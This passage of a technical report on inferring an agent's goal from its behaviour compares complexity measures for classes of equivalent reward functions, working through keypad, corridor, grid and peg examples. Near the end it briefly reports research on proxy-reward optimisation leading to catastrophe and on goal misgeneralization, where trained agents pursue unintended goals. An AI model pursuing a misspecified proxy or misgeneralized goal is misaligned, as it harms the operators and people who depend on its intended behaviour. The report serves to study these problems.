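‖r⊥‖² / (2σ² ln 2) + constant.

The densest member of the class, r⊥, is also the standard form, so the other two rules give the same expression with a different constant. Neither constant depends on the class, so all three rules rank goals in the same order.

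In the earlier three-cell corridor, the least sum of squares is 0.92 for the goal reward and 2.44 for the reward that gives 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. With σ equal to 1, the first terms are 0.66 and 1.76 bits, so the second reward is 1.10 bits more complex under every rule.

This comparison depends on the scale. Doubling the goal reward raises its figure from 0.66 to 2.64 bits, although the goal is the same. If the classes include rescaled rewards, the distribution doesn't distinguish between goals. It is the same in every direction, so r⊥ is equally likely to point anywhere, and every class except that of the zero reward has the same mass. The shortest-member rule then gives no answer for these classes, since shrinking a nonzero reward always lowers its sum of squares.

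Pythagoras' theorem does not apply to the L1 cost, the sum of absolute values. Take a world with two states, each with two actions, where every action ends the episode. Shaping changes both rewards in a state by the same amount, so a class is fixed by the difference between the two rewards in each state. Call these differences u and v. If the density is proportional to exp(−L1 cost), the lowest cost in the class is |u| + |v|, and integrating over all potentials gives a mass proportional to

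(1 + |u|)(1 + |v|) exp(−|u| − |v|).

| | u = 2, v = 0 | u = 1.1, v = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest L1 cost | 2 | 2.2 |
| Mass under the L1 density | 0.406 | 0.489 |
| Lowest sum of squares | 2 | 1.21 |

The best member of the first class has a smaller L1 norm than the best member of the second, but the second class has more mass. When one reward in a state is positive and the other negative, adding the same small amount to both leaves the L1 norm unchanged, so more than one member has the smallest norm. In the second class this can happen in both states at once, so a much larger set of members ties for the smallest norm. If the sum of squares replaces the L1 norm, the second goal is simpler under every rule.

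The rules disagree on optimal-policy classes for a different reason. If each state has one best action, the class is a solid region rather than a flat sheet. Multiplying a reward by a small positive number keeps it in its region, so every region contains rewards arbitrarily close to zero, and the least sum of squares can't distinguish between regions. Their masses still differ, as in the earlier tree example, where this holds for any continuous distribution of independent leaf rewards, including a Gaussian.

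### Sets without a computable standard form

Without a computable standard form, a set can have a large total weight even though all its members are complex. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) gives the example of the set of all n-bit strings whose complexity is close to n. If n is 1,000 and "close" means at least 990, the shortest-member rule gives at least 990 bits. But a program that prints 1,000 coin tosses produces a member of the set more than 99.9% of the time, so the class-mass rule gives little more than the length of that program's instructions.

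Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, shows that such sets are unusual. Apart from logarithmic terms, the gap between the complexity of the simplest member and the complexity computed from the total weight is at most the information the set carries about the halting problem. This information is the number of bits by which the set's description shrinks if we supply an infinite list of which programs eventually stop. No computer can produce that list, and Levin argues that no natural or artificial process can generate a set with much information about it. The gap should therefore be small for any finite collection of rewards that someone has produced.

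Muchnik and colleagues prove a version of this result with a game. Alice gradually gives weight to objects, and Bob tries to mark at least one object in every heavy set. Bob marks at random: whenever Alice adds a weight of ε to an object, he marks it with probability c × 2^k × ε. The probability that a set with a total weight of 2^(−k) has no marked member is then at most e^(−c). Bob marks about c × 2^k objects in total, so giving an object's position in the list of marked objects takes about k + log₂ c bits. Since this random strategy has some chance of winning however Alice plays, Bob must also have a fixed winning strategy, which a program can carry out. The result applies to every finite set that is a typical outcome of some simple random process.

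Epstein extends the idea to functions, which helps an observer who knows a reward's values on only some of the steps in an infinite environment. If a random process F generates a function that matches the known values with probability 2^(−k), then some function that matches them can be described in about K(F) + k bits. The exception is again when the known values contain information about the halting problem.

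### When equivalence is undecidable

In an infinite environment, a reward is a program rather than a finite table, and no algorithm can always decide whether two programs compute the same function. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that no algorithm can therefore compute, or even converge to, the length of the shortest program equivalent to a given one. Compressing the text of the given program is a poor substitute, because the compressed version still contains instructions that do nothing. Hutter instead uses the length of the shortest program that can be proved equivalent to the given one. An observer can approximate this length from above by searching through all proofs.

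If "equivalent" means "provably equivalent", no standard form is computable, because comparing standard forms would decide whether any two rewards are equivalent. The shortest-member and class-mass rules still almost agree. A program can search for descriptions and proofs at the same time, grouping rewards once it has proved them equivalent. When a group's total weight reaches 2^(−k) and none of its members is on a numbered list, the program adds one. Groups may merge later, but each entry accounts for at least 2^(−k) of weight that no earlier entry had used, so the list has at most 2^k entries. Any class with a mass above 2^(−k) has a member on the list, and describing that member takes k bits, the bits needed to state k, and a constant. If the class-mass rule gives 100 bits, the gap is about a dozen bits plus the constant.

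The known bounds are much weaker for programs that never finish. Suppose an infinite maze has a set S of goal cells, and a program specifies S by printing these cells one after another for ever. Let R(S) be the probability that a random program prints exactly S, and D(S) the length of the shortest program that does. Solovay proved in the 1970s that D(S) is at most three times −log₂ R(S), apart from a small logarithmic term. *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023, revised in 2025 or later) lowers the factor from 3 to 2. If −log₂ R(S) is 100, the shortest program therefore has at most about 200 bits, instead of 300. The best possible factor is between 1 and 2.

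The proof of the coding theorem doesn't carry over, because it relies on programs that halt. Once a program has halted, its output and its contribution to that output's weight are final. A program that is still printing a list may add another cell at any time, which moves its weight to a different set. Researchers already knew the factor of 2 for finite sets, and Shekhovtsov and colleagues extend it to infinite ones. They show that every set S with positive R(S) has a finite subset that is at least as hard to describe as S and that random programs print almost as often as S. The method behind the factor of 2 cannot lower the factor, because the method relies on a strategy for a combinatorial game, and Ageev proved that no strategy for that game does better. A related game, Cats versus Ants, might still yield a lower factor.

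### Infinite sequences

Reward values that aren't fractions, such as √2, have infinitely many digits with no repeating pattern, so a program can only keep printing more of them. The total weight of a string x is then the probability that a random program's output begins with x. The matching length, Km(x), is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Schmidhuber recounts in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that Levin conjectured the two agree up to a constant, and that Gács disproved this.

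The gap is small, though. Schmidhuber gives an upper bound equal to the number of bits needed to state −log₂ of the total weight, plus a constant. If that logarithm is 1,000, stating it takes about 17 bits. Gács's lower bound on the gap was a version of the inverse Ackermann function, which is almost constant. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) raised the lower bound to a function of order log log, which still grows slowly.

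Another difference on sequences is that the weights 2^(−Km(x)) don't behave like probabilities, as *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows. If the shortest program for x goes on to print a 0, then x followed by 0 has the same weight as x. But x followed by 1 has some weight too, so the two continuations together have more weight than x. An observer who needs probabilities for the next digit therefore has to use the total weight of all programs.

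### Limited time

A limit on computing time undermines the agreement more seriously, because the short program in the proof of the coding theorem has to run all the long ones. Levin's measure Kt accounts for time by adding log₂ of a program's running time to its length. Oliveira's *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity* introduces a randomised version, rKt, which allows programs to use random bits as long as they print the right object with probability at least 2/3.

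Lu and Oliveira proved a coding theorem for rKt and later returned to the problem with Zimand. According to *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024), their bounds are longer than the total weight alone would suggest. A stricter measure, rK^poly, requires the program to finish in time polynomial in the length of its output. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), nobody has proved an optimal coding theorem for this measure that covers every distribution a fast program can sample from. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima have proved one for distributions in which a fast program can predict the next bit. Modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. If they do not, an average-case version of the theorem holds for every distribution a fast program can sample from.

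An optimal theorem holds for a looser measure, pK^poly, which lets the program depend on a shared string of random bits without counting those bits towards its length. The resulting number is still hard to compute. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a time-limited total weight whose logarithm closely follows this kind of probabilistic complexity, but standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast algorithm can compute that weight.

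In goal attribution, counting computation time towards complexity stops a goal's complexity from reducing to the policy's length, but it also removes the general guarantee that the three rules agree. The canonical-form rule is the most vulnerable because levelling a reward may require visiting every state. In an environment with 10⁴⁰ states, a program can often tell almost instantly whether a step reaches the goal. Under Kt, visiting all 10⁴⁰ states to level the same reward would add 133 bits to the complexity of the canonical form and none to that of the shortest equivalent reward.

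### Small languages and large constants

None of these theorems gives a guarantee to an observer who uses a narrow language. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that Levin's proof relies on the total weight being uncomputable, and fails for distributions that a program can compute. The language behind the 792-bit gap and the table language for the corridor both give distributions that a program can compute.

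Natural processes don't run random programs on universal machines either, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes this point, but adds that many real-world systems show a similar tendency, known as simplicity bias, to produce simple outputs more often than complex ones. Simplicity bias may make short goals more likely in practice, but it doesn't bound the gap between two rules.

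A universal language gives a bound, but it can be too loose to use. Hutter warns that O(1) notation can be severely misleading, since even 10⁴² counts as O(1). Grünwald and Vitányi's bound on the difference in length between the shortest programs in LISP and Java is twice the combined length of two compilers. If each compiler takes only 10 kilobytes, that is 320,000 bits. For goals that take a few dozen bits, such as those in the small grids, an observer must choose a language and calculate all three numbers to find out whether the rules agree.

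## Cases where a dense reward is far shorter than the sparse one intended

A dense reward can take a few bits to write when the sparse reward its designer had in mind takes a hundred or more. This seems to conflict with the bound on how far the three rules can differ. The four cases below have gaps of this kind, and the gaps arise for different reasons. (As before, examples and calculations without a cited source are original to this report.)

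Most of the examples use a small formula language in which every formula has an exact length. The language has 16 symbols, so each takes four bits. They include s and s′ for the states before and after a step, the constants −1, 0 and 1, and the operators +, −, × and =. An equation has the value 1 if true and 0 if false. Another symbol marks the start of a whole number, which is written in a fixed number of bits. Operators come before the terms they combine, so it is clear where a formula ends. For example, s′ − s is written as "− s′ s", which takes 12 bits.

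### A penalty for every step

Suppose every step costs 1 until the episode ends. Let Φ be −1/(1 − γ) in every state before the end, which is the return of an agent that never finishes, and 0 at the end. Shaping the penalty with this potential gives

−1 − γ/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) = 0 for a step that does not end the episode,
−1 + 0 + 1/(1 − γ) = γ/(1 − γ) for the step that does.

In any environment with a discount of 0.9, including the four-cell grid, the penalty is therefore equivalent to a single reward of 9 for finishing.

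The potential must again be zero at the end. If Φ were −10 at the end too, shaping would turn the penalty into 0 on every step, and every policy would be optimal. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 and the other 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending worth 0 whenever γ is above 10/99. In a task that never ends, a constant penalty has no effect on behaviour, because a potential can cancel any constant, as Gleave and colleagues note.

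Suppose an agent at a keypad enters one 128-bit code per step, and the episode ends only when it enters the right one. The goal reward, "1 if s′ is this code", takes 140 bits, 12 for its three symbols and 128 for the code. The penalty takes only 4 bits, but it also makes it optimal to enter the right code, one of 2¹²⁸, immediately.

The missing 128 bits are in the ending rule, which the observer must know to work out what behaviour is optimal under the penalty. If the language has a symbol for "this step ends the episode", the goal reward also takes 4 bits. The class then has two 4-bit descriptions, so the shortest-member rule gives 4 bits and the class-mass rule gives about 3. The canonical-form rule can level the reward with a reference policy that never enters the right code. This is equivalent to the shaping above and, after rescaling, produces the goal reward, so this rule also gives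 4 bits. Without the symbol, the first two rules give about 4 bits, but the canonical-form rule gives 140.

White (2016), in *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, proposes a way of describing tasks that avoids this imbalance. The ending rule belongs to the task instead of the environment, in the form of a discount that can differ from step to step and is zero on the step that ends the episode. In White's main example, a taxi collects a passenger and pays a small extra cost for turning. The reward function is the same throughout, but the behaviour depends on the discount:

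- With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, the taxi takes the best route, for a total reward of −7.7.
- With a discount of 0 at the pickup, it ignores what comes afterwards and has to make more turns, for a total of −8.
- With a discount of 0 whenever it is at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, it hovers there and never delivers the passenger.

So the ending rule specifies part of the goal. Under White's scheme, the keypad task takes 144 bits with either reward, 4 for the reward and 140 for the ending rule.

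The penalty favours any ending, not just the one the designer wanted. If the keypad also had a button for giving up, pressing it would be as good as entering the code. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) deal with a similar problem in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, where they train robots with a reward of −1 per step. Running out of time resets the robot but doesn't end the episode. A robot that times out three times, after 100 steps each time, loses another 20 for each reset and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

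The equivalence also requires a discount below 1. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study worlds with traps, such as staircases that a robot can fall down. They show that with a penalty per action and no discounting, the optimal plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. With discounting, neither the penalty nor the goal reward guarantees this. Suppose a two-step route succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise traps the agent forever, while a ten-step route always succeeds. With a penalty of 1 per action and a discount of 0.9, the risky route has an expected return of −2.71 and the safe route −6.51, so the risky route is better. Without discounting, the risky route's expected return is minus infinity and the safe route's is −10, so the safe route is better.

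### A million cells in a row

A corridor has cells numbered from 1 to 1,000,000 and a wall at each end. The agent can step left or right, and episodes never end. The designer wants the agent to reach the last cell, so the intended reward is "1 if s′ = 1,000,000". This takes 32 bits, 20 of them for the cell's number. The dense reward s′ − s takes 12 bits. It is 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and 0 for a bump into a wall.

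This dense reward splits into two parts:

s′ − s = (1 − γ)s′ + (γs′ − s).

The second part is potential shaping with Φ(s) = s, so the reward s′ − s is in the same shaping class as (1 − γ)s′. Rescaling that gives s′, a reward equal to the number of the cell the agent enters, which takes only 4 bits.

Both s′ and the last-cell reward make it optimal to go right from every cell, so they belong to the same optimal-policy class. But they are not in the same shaping class, because shaping and rescaling cannot break a tie between two policies that start in the same cell. From the first cell, one policy bumps into the wall forever and another shuttles between the first two cells. Under the last-cell reward, both have a return of 0. Under s′ − s, with a discount of 0.9, bumping still has a return of 0, but shuttling has a return of 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53.

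Gleave and colleagues compare similar rewards for an agent that moves along a line and tries to reach the origin. One reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, a second adds shaping based on the distance, and a third is minus the distance. Their EPIC measure puts the first two less than 0.001 apart. The third differs because, like s′ in the corridor, it also ranks policies that never arrive.

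Under the shortest-member rule, the class of s′ has a complexity of 4 bits and the class of the last-cell reward has a complexity of 32 bits. The class-mass rule gives about 3 and 30 bits. Rewarding the old position s is equivalent to rewarding the new position s′, so the class of s′ has two 4-bit descriptions. The last-cell reward has four 32-bit descriptions, since its formula can use either state and the two sides of the equation can be swapped.

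EPIC's standard form with uniform weights subtracts the average reward. Scaled to whole numbers, the dense reward s′ becomes 2s′ − 1,000,001 (40 bits), and the last-cell reward becomes 1,000,000 × (s′ = 1,000,000) − 1 (48 bits). The gap shrinks from 28 bits to 8 because both standard forms contain a number that depends on the corridor's length. The dense reward was short only because its description leaves out the wall, which determines where the agent stops. A symbol for "the last cell" would shorten the intended reward to 12 bits.

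Now suppose the cells have irregular heights that rise to a single peak and then fall, and the agent can also stay where it is. A reward equal to the height of the agent's new cell at each step makes climbing optimal, because a climbing agent is always as high as it could be by that step. If the environment supplies the heights, this reward can be written as a single symbol.

"1 at the highest cell" is also short in a language that can search, but a program that searches for that cell has to look up a million heights. Under Levin's Kt, the search adds about 20 bits, as many as it takes to write out the cell's number. If there is only one peak, a program can avoid the search by checking that neither neighbouring cell is higher. If the environment doesn't supply the heights, the dense reward is longer than the sparse one, because it has to list a million heights while the sparse one still needs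 only 20 bits to identify the peak.

### The corner of a grid, in three languages

In the ten-by-ten Goal grid of Jenner and Gleave, the goal is the top right corner. The agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one, so there are 460 possible steps (100 stays and 360 moves). Only three of them end at the goal, namely the two moves into it and the stay there. Let x and y be coordinates from 1 to 10, with the goal at (10, 10). Suppose the discount is 0.9 and episodes never end.

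The first language lists the steps with non-zero reward. It uses 9 bits for the number of entries, then 15 bits per entry, of which 9 identify the step and 6 give its reward as a positive or negative whole number. The goal reward has three entries and takes 54 bits. If the designer shapes it using minus the distance to the goal as the potential, and multiplies by 10 to get whole numbers, the reward is non-zero on 442 steps and the list takes 6,639 bits. The terms cancel on the other 18 steps. With other potentials, the reward can be non-zero on all 460 steps.

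Every member of the goal reward's shaping class has at least three non-zero steps, so the shortest-member rule gives 54 bits. The goal reward has exactly three, as does one other member, which rewards the steps that start at the goal. Each can use any value from 1 to 31, which makes 62 descriptions of 54 bits, so the class-mass rule gives about 48 bits. Levelling with a policy that always stays put, then rescaling, gives a standard form with 1 for entering the goal and −1 for leaving it. This form has four non-zero steps and takes 69 bits.

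The second language, the formula language, has symbols for the coordinates before and after a step and uses five bits for each whole number. The dense reward x′ + y′ takes 12 bits and makes the same actions optimal in every cell as the goal reward, which is written as "x′ + y′ = 20" and takes 25 bits. The dense reward is shorter only because the goal is in a corner, where the walls stop the agent. If the goal were at (4, 7), a dense reward would have to contain those coordinates too.

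In the third language, a reward is a weighted sum of x, y, x′ and y′, with four bits for each weight. The reward x′ + y′ takes 16 bits, but no weights can express the goal reward. A weighted sum changes by the same amount with every step to the right, so it cannot stay at 0 along a row and then jump to 1. Potential shaping does not help, because no member of the goal reward's class is a weighted sum of the coordinates. An observer who uses this language therefore cannot attribute the intended goal, and may report x′ + y′ because nothing closer is available.

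Whether a reward is sparse also depends on the language. Jenner and Gleave suggest that, with some tools, a reward that depends on few features may be easier to inspect than one that is zero on most steps. If sparse means depending on few features, then x′ + y′ is sparse.

### Putting a peg in a hole

For some robot tasks, the sparse and dense rewards are about equally easy to write. *Reinforcement Learning for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks in the Neurorobotics Platform* (2022) gives a robot arm a reward of 1 if its distance d from the target is below a threshold. Otherwise, the sparse reward is 0 and the dense reward is −d. Both need the same measurement and threshold.

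A reward for inserting a peg is harder to specify. Gleave and colleagues cite this as a simple task for which designers usually have to learn the reward from data if the robot sees only camera images. Suppose the success test is a neural network with 100,000 16-bit weights, or 1.6 million bits. If the environment supplies the coordinates of the peg and the hole, a dense reward equal to the negative distance between them takes only a few dozen symbols.

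But the distance reward can make different actions optimal than a reward for success does. In a related task, a robot pushes a puck into a slot that has walls on three sides. Suppose the puck is behind the closed end, 5 centimetres from the target, and the only way in takes it up to 15 centimetres from the target before coming back. If the robot leaves the puck there, it loses 5 per step, a discounted total of 50 with a discount factor of 0.9. If it moves the puck away at one centimetre per step, it loses 62.8 in the first ten steps alone, after discounting. The distance reward therefore makes it better to leave the puck against the wall, while a reward for success makes it optimal to go round.

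A designer can use distance safely by turning it into a potential and adding the resulting shaping term to the sparse reward for success. But the natural way to write the combined reward includes the success test, so it is longer than the sparse reward alone.

*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (Koprulu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a better potential for the slot task from demonstrations and a learned estimate of how many steps a short push takes. Robots trained with both the demonstrations and the shaped reward succeeded in 99% of attempts on average, compared with 30% for robots that had the demonstrations but no shaping. The potential is 1 at the goal instead of 0, but because it is the same at every successful ending, this only multiplies the reward for success by 1 + γ. The dense reward is equivalent to the sparse one, but it requires a learned function and a set of demonstrations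 as well as the test for success.

If the environment ends the episode when the peg is in place, a penalty of 1 per step is enough. The long success test is then part of the ending rule, as the code was in the keypad example. Vasan and colleagues give a simulated two-jointed arm −1 per step and end the episode only when the fingertip reaches the target at almost zero speed, so that requirement is in the ending rule rather than the reward.

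They compared this penalty with a distance-based reward and with a reward of 1 for each step inside the target. Agents with the distance-based reward learned fastest, but those with the penalty eventually reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one. In the hard version, agents with the penalty also scored higher on the distance-based reward than agents trained on it. The agents trained on the distance-based reward had therefore not found an optimal policy for it, so the experiment compares how well the rewards work in training, not which policies they make optimal.

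### Where a large gap comes from

In a finite environment where all rewards are fractions, a program can compute the sparsest member of a shaping class from any other member. It tries every set of steps, starting with the smallest, and solves linear equations to check whether some potential makes the reward zero outside that set. If R is the dense reward, the earlier argument for standard forms gives

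K(sparsest equivalent reward) ≤ K(R) + c,

where c is the length of the search program and the environment is supplied to both sides.

A gap of 28 or 136 bits is consistent with this inequality because c may be a few thousand bits, but a gap that keeps growing as the world gets larger contradicts it. For a keypad with n-bit codes, the gap is n + 8 bits, while c stays the same. A growing gap can arise in four ways.

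**The language is restricted.** A list of steps cannot express a potential, and a weighted sum of coordinates cannot pick out one cell. Neither can express the search program.

**The measure counts computation.** The search for the sparsest member may have to try 2⁴⁶⁰ sets of steps in the ten-by-ten grid. On the ridge, even searching for the highest cell can add as much to the complexity as naming it.

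A measure that includes the agent's learning time would widen the gap further. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds that learning time under a sparse reward grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but hardly depends on the number of time steps. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that exploration becomes tractable if the designer penalises every action or changes the values the algorithm starts with. With discounting, the action penalty and the goal reward express the same goal, so such a measure can assign two complexities to one goal. A dense reward does not guarantee fast learning, though. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares two fully dense rewards, and the one that barely distinguishes good actions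 from bad ones performs much worse.

**The observer counts the environment's information for one reward but not for the other.** This happens at the keypad if the penalty's length leaves out the ending rule while the goal reward's length has to include the code. ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* describes an extreme case. It rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and adds two permanent states, success and failure, to any environment. On each step, the agent moves to success with probability (1 − γ)r and to failure with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r), where r is the rescaled reward for that step. Otherwise it carries on as before. The policy most likely to reach success is also the best policy for the original reward. Every goal then has the same short description, "reach success", because the environment contains the whole reward function.

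Task languages can also hide information. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes rewards as small diagrams with labelled arrows. In an office grid, a diagram with two working states and an ending can express "bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations". The diagram is this short because a separate labelling function detects when the agent is at the coffee machine, the office or a decoration. For the peg, the label would be "the peg is in the hole", and the labelling function would contain the whole success test.

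A comparison of rewards is fair only if the description language and the free information are fixed before anyone looks at the candidates. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) does this with rewards for compressing data, fixing the language and all background information before choosing the experiment.

The dense rewards are not equivalent to the intended ones. The reward s′ in the corridor and x′ + y′ in the grid have only their optimal actions in common with the intended rewards, and the distance reward for the slot has different optimal actions.

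The table gives the complexity of each shaping class in bits. In the grid, the figures for the canonical-form rule are based on the most direct way of writing that form.

| World and language | Reward | Class mass | Shortest member | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad, with a symbol for the ending | Penalty or goal reward | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Keypad, without that symbol | Penalty or goal reward | 4 | 4 | 140 |
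| Corridor, formulas | s′ − s | 3 | 4 | 40 |
| Corridor, formulas | Last cell | 30 | 32 | 48 |
| Grid, list of steps | Corner | 48 | 54 | 69 |
| Grid, formulas | x′ + y′ | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| Grid, formulas | Corner | 21 | 25 | 54 |
| Grid, weighted sums | x′ + y′ | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Grid, weighted sums | Corner | No description | No description | No description |
| Peg, neural network | Success test | At most 1.6 million | At most 1.6 million | Unknown |

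### Does the shortest reward misstate the goal?

On Abel and Ho's view of rewards as syntax, the keypad penalty expresses the designer's goal as accurately as the reward for entering the code, since both rank all policies the same way. Vasan and colleagues prefer the penalty as a statement of what the designer wants, because it doesn't specify how the robot should reach the target. They call it an extreme form of sparse reward, since its value never changes and the agent can judge how well it did only from the total.

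On the opposite view, a designer's true preferences may be far too complex for a short reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, distinguish the designer's true reward from the proxy the agent optimises. If the agent builds the proxy from a message of k bits, the proxy can contain at most k bits of information about the true reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent optimising a fixed proxy over outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of this information.

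They illustrate the danger with a humanoid robot. If an untrained network chooses its actions, the robot just falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They also describe a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. This reward is easy to state but may omit much of what the operator cares about.

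These answers conflict less than they seem to. The information bound applies to everything the designer communicates, which at the keypad includes both the penalty and the ending rule. If the designer chose the code, the message contains the code's 128 bits even though the reward takes only 4. A short reward from the same shaping class as the true reward preserves everything about how the designer ranks policies in that environment. It is risky to choose a short reward from a wider class, or one that is not equivalent at all.

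The corridor shows how different two rewards in a wider equivalence class can be. With a discount of 0.9, the best possible return from the first cell under the last-cell reward is less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰, so almost any behaviour from there is very close to optimal. Under s′ − s, the best return is about 10, and an agent that stays in the first cell gets 0. Because goal attribution allows for nearly optimal behaviour, it can attribute the last-cell reward to an agent that never moves while ruling out s′ − s.

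The two rewards also combine differently with other goals. This matters because Abel and Ho consider it a central property of goals that they can be combined. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.05 for every step that ends in the first cell. An agent that starts there and pursues the last-cell reward now does best by staying, for a return of 0.5, while one that pursues s′ − s still goes right. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping would still give the same behaviour, because adding the same extra reward to both leaves their difference unchanged. If they also differ in scale, the designer has to rescale the extra reward to match.

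A designer may also think of the goal in a shorter form than the one they would give if asked. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that people who process rewards faster also learn better, and suggests that efficient learning depends on compressing complex information about a goal into a stable reward function. If so, the long sparse reward is not always the more faithful record of what the designer had in mind. Comparing the two lengths can't show which reward is more faithful, because description length measures only a reward or a class of rewards.

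## What the choice of rule predicts in a new environment

An observer who attributes a goal often wants to predict what the agent will do somewhere else, such as in a maze with different walls. Whether it matters which equivalent reward the observer picks depends on the class and on what changes. (As before, examples and calculations without a cited source are original to this report.)

### Which classes hold together

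All rewards in a shaping class have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics, so the choice among them doesn't change what we predict a perfect optimiser will do. This may not hold if the discount changes. In the four-cell grid with the distance-shaped reward and a discount of 0.9, going straight to G is worth 2.9 and bumping into a wall forever is worth 2. If the discount rises to 0.99 and the reward stays as written, going to G is worth about 3.1 and bumping forever is worth 20.

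A new ending rule can do the same. Suppose the discount stays at 0.9, but episodes now also end in B. Under the goal reward, the agent should go through C to G. Under the step cost, it should go right and stop in B, for a return of −1 instead of −1.9.

Two rewards in the same ordering class can rank policies differently when the dynamics change. In the earlier slippery grid, adding 1 for a successful move right from A and subtracting 4 for a failed one made no difference. If the floor is repaired so that the move always succeeds, the agent gets the extra 1 every time it moves right from A. Moving back and forth between A and B forever is then worth about 5.3, while going to G through B is worth 1.9.

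Gleave and colleagues illustrate the optimal-policy class with a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Both rankings lead to A, but if A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Choosing one reward from this class therefore means predicting how the agent will behave when the environment changes.

Gleave and colleagues tested how well learned rewards transfer in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall. They learned rewards from data in one maze, then trained new agents on those rewards in the same maze and in a maze with the wall moved. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on steps taken by a random policy, and the new agents' average return under the true reward.

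| Reward used in training | Distance | Original maze | Wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

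The two methods that learned from demonstrations trained a policy alongside the reward. Those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. New agents trained on the same rewards failed even in that maze, so a policy's good behaviour was weak evidence that its reward could be used to train another agent.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward so that distance measures would underestimate how much it differs from the true reward. The two match except near one spot, where Mirage gives more reward than the real goal does. A random policy rarely visits that spot, so the distance measured from its steps is small. When they added an expert's steps to the random ones, the distance rose to 0.397.

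### A longer corridor

Suppose an agent has always gone right in the million-cell corridor from earlier, and a builder then adds another million cells beyond the old end. Three goals fit the agent's past behaviour. The lengths below are made up, and each goal's share of the weight is proportional to 2^(−length). "Right" means the direction, regardless of how the cells are numbered.

| Goal | Bits | Share of weight | In the longer corridor | In a mirrored corridor |
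|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 12 | 80% | New end | Cell 1 |
| Reach the last cell | 14 | 20% | New end | Cell 1,000,000 |
| Reach cell 1,000,000 | 30 | 0.0003% | Old end | Cell 1,000,000 |

In the old corridor, the second and third goals are the same reward because they give the same value on every step. They differ only when an observer applies their descriptions to new cells. The forecast therefore depends on descriptions as well as values, and even being in the same shaping class doesn't guarantee the same behaviour when someone adds new states.

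An agent with the third goal would stop at the old end, or shuttle back and forth there if it cannot stand still. The probability of this is

2⁻³⁰ / (2⁻¹² + 2⁻¹⁴ + 2⁻³⁰) ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million.

The shortest-member rule gives the old class 12 bits. An observer who treats the shortest member as the agent's goal would predict with certainty where the agent ends up in the new environment. The canonical-form rule gives 12, 14 or 30 bits, depending on which goal the observer has made standard, and that choice also determines the prediction. If the standard form is a table of values for the old cells, the observer has no basis for predicting what the agent will do in the new ones. The class-mass rule gives 11.7 bits, but this figure combines goals that lead to different places.

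To forecast, the observer has to split the old class 𝒞 by what its members would do in the new environment. Let 𝒞_b be the part that leads to behaviour b. Then

P(b) = 2^(K_mass(𝒞) − K_mass(𝒞_b)).

For stopping at the old end, this is 2^(11.7 − 30), the same 3 in a million. "Go right" and "reach the last cell" belong in one sum here because they produce the same behaviour in the longer corridor. They go in separate sums for the mirrored corridor, where they produce different behaviour.

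Several longer goals can also outweigh the shortest one. If a 12-bit goal led to the old end and eight 14-bit goals led to the new one, the agent would carry on to the new end with probability 2/3.

The forecast also depends on the language. If a painted line marks the old end and the language has a symbol for the line, "reach the line" might take 14 bits instead of 30, which would raise the probability of stopping there from 3 in a million to 1 in 6. This arithmetic does not show that agents acquire goals in proportion to these weights.

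### What trained agents do

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran early experiments on this question in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained neural networks on simple video games, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and then changed one feature of the game. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent in the new setting but pursues something other than its training reward.

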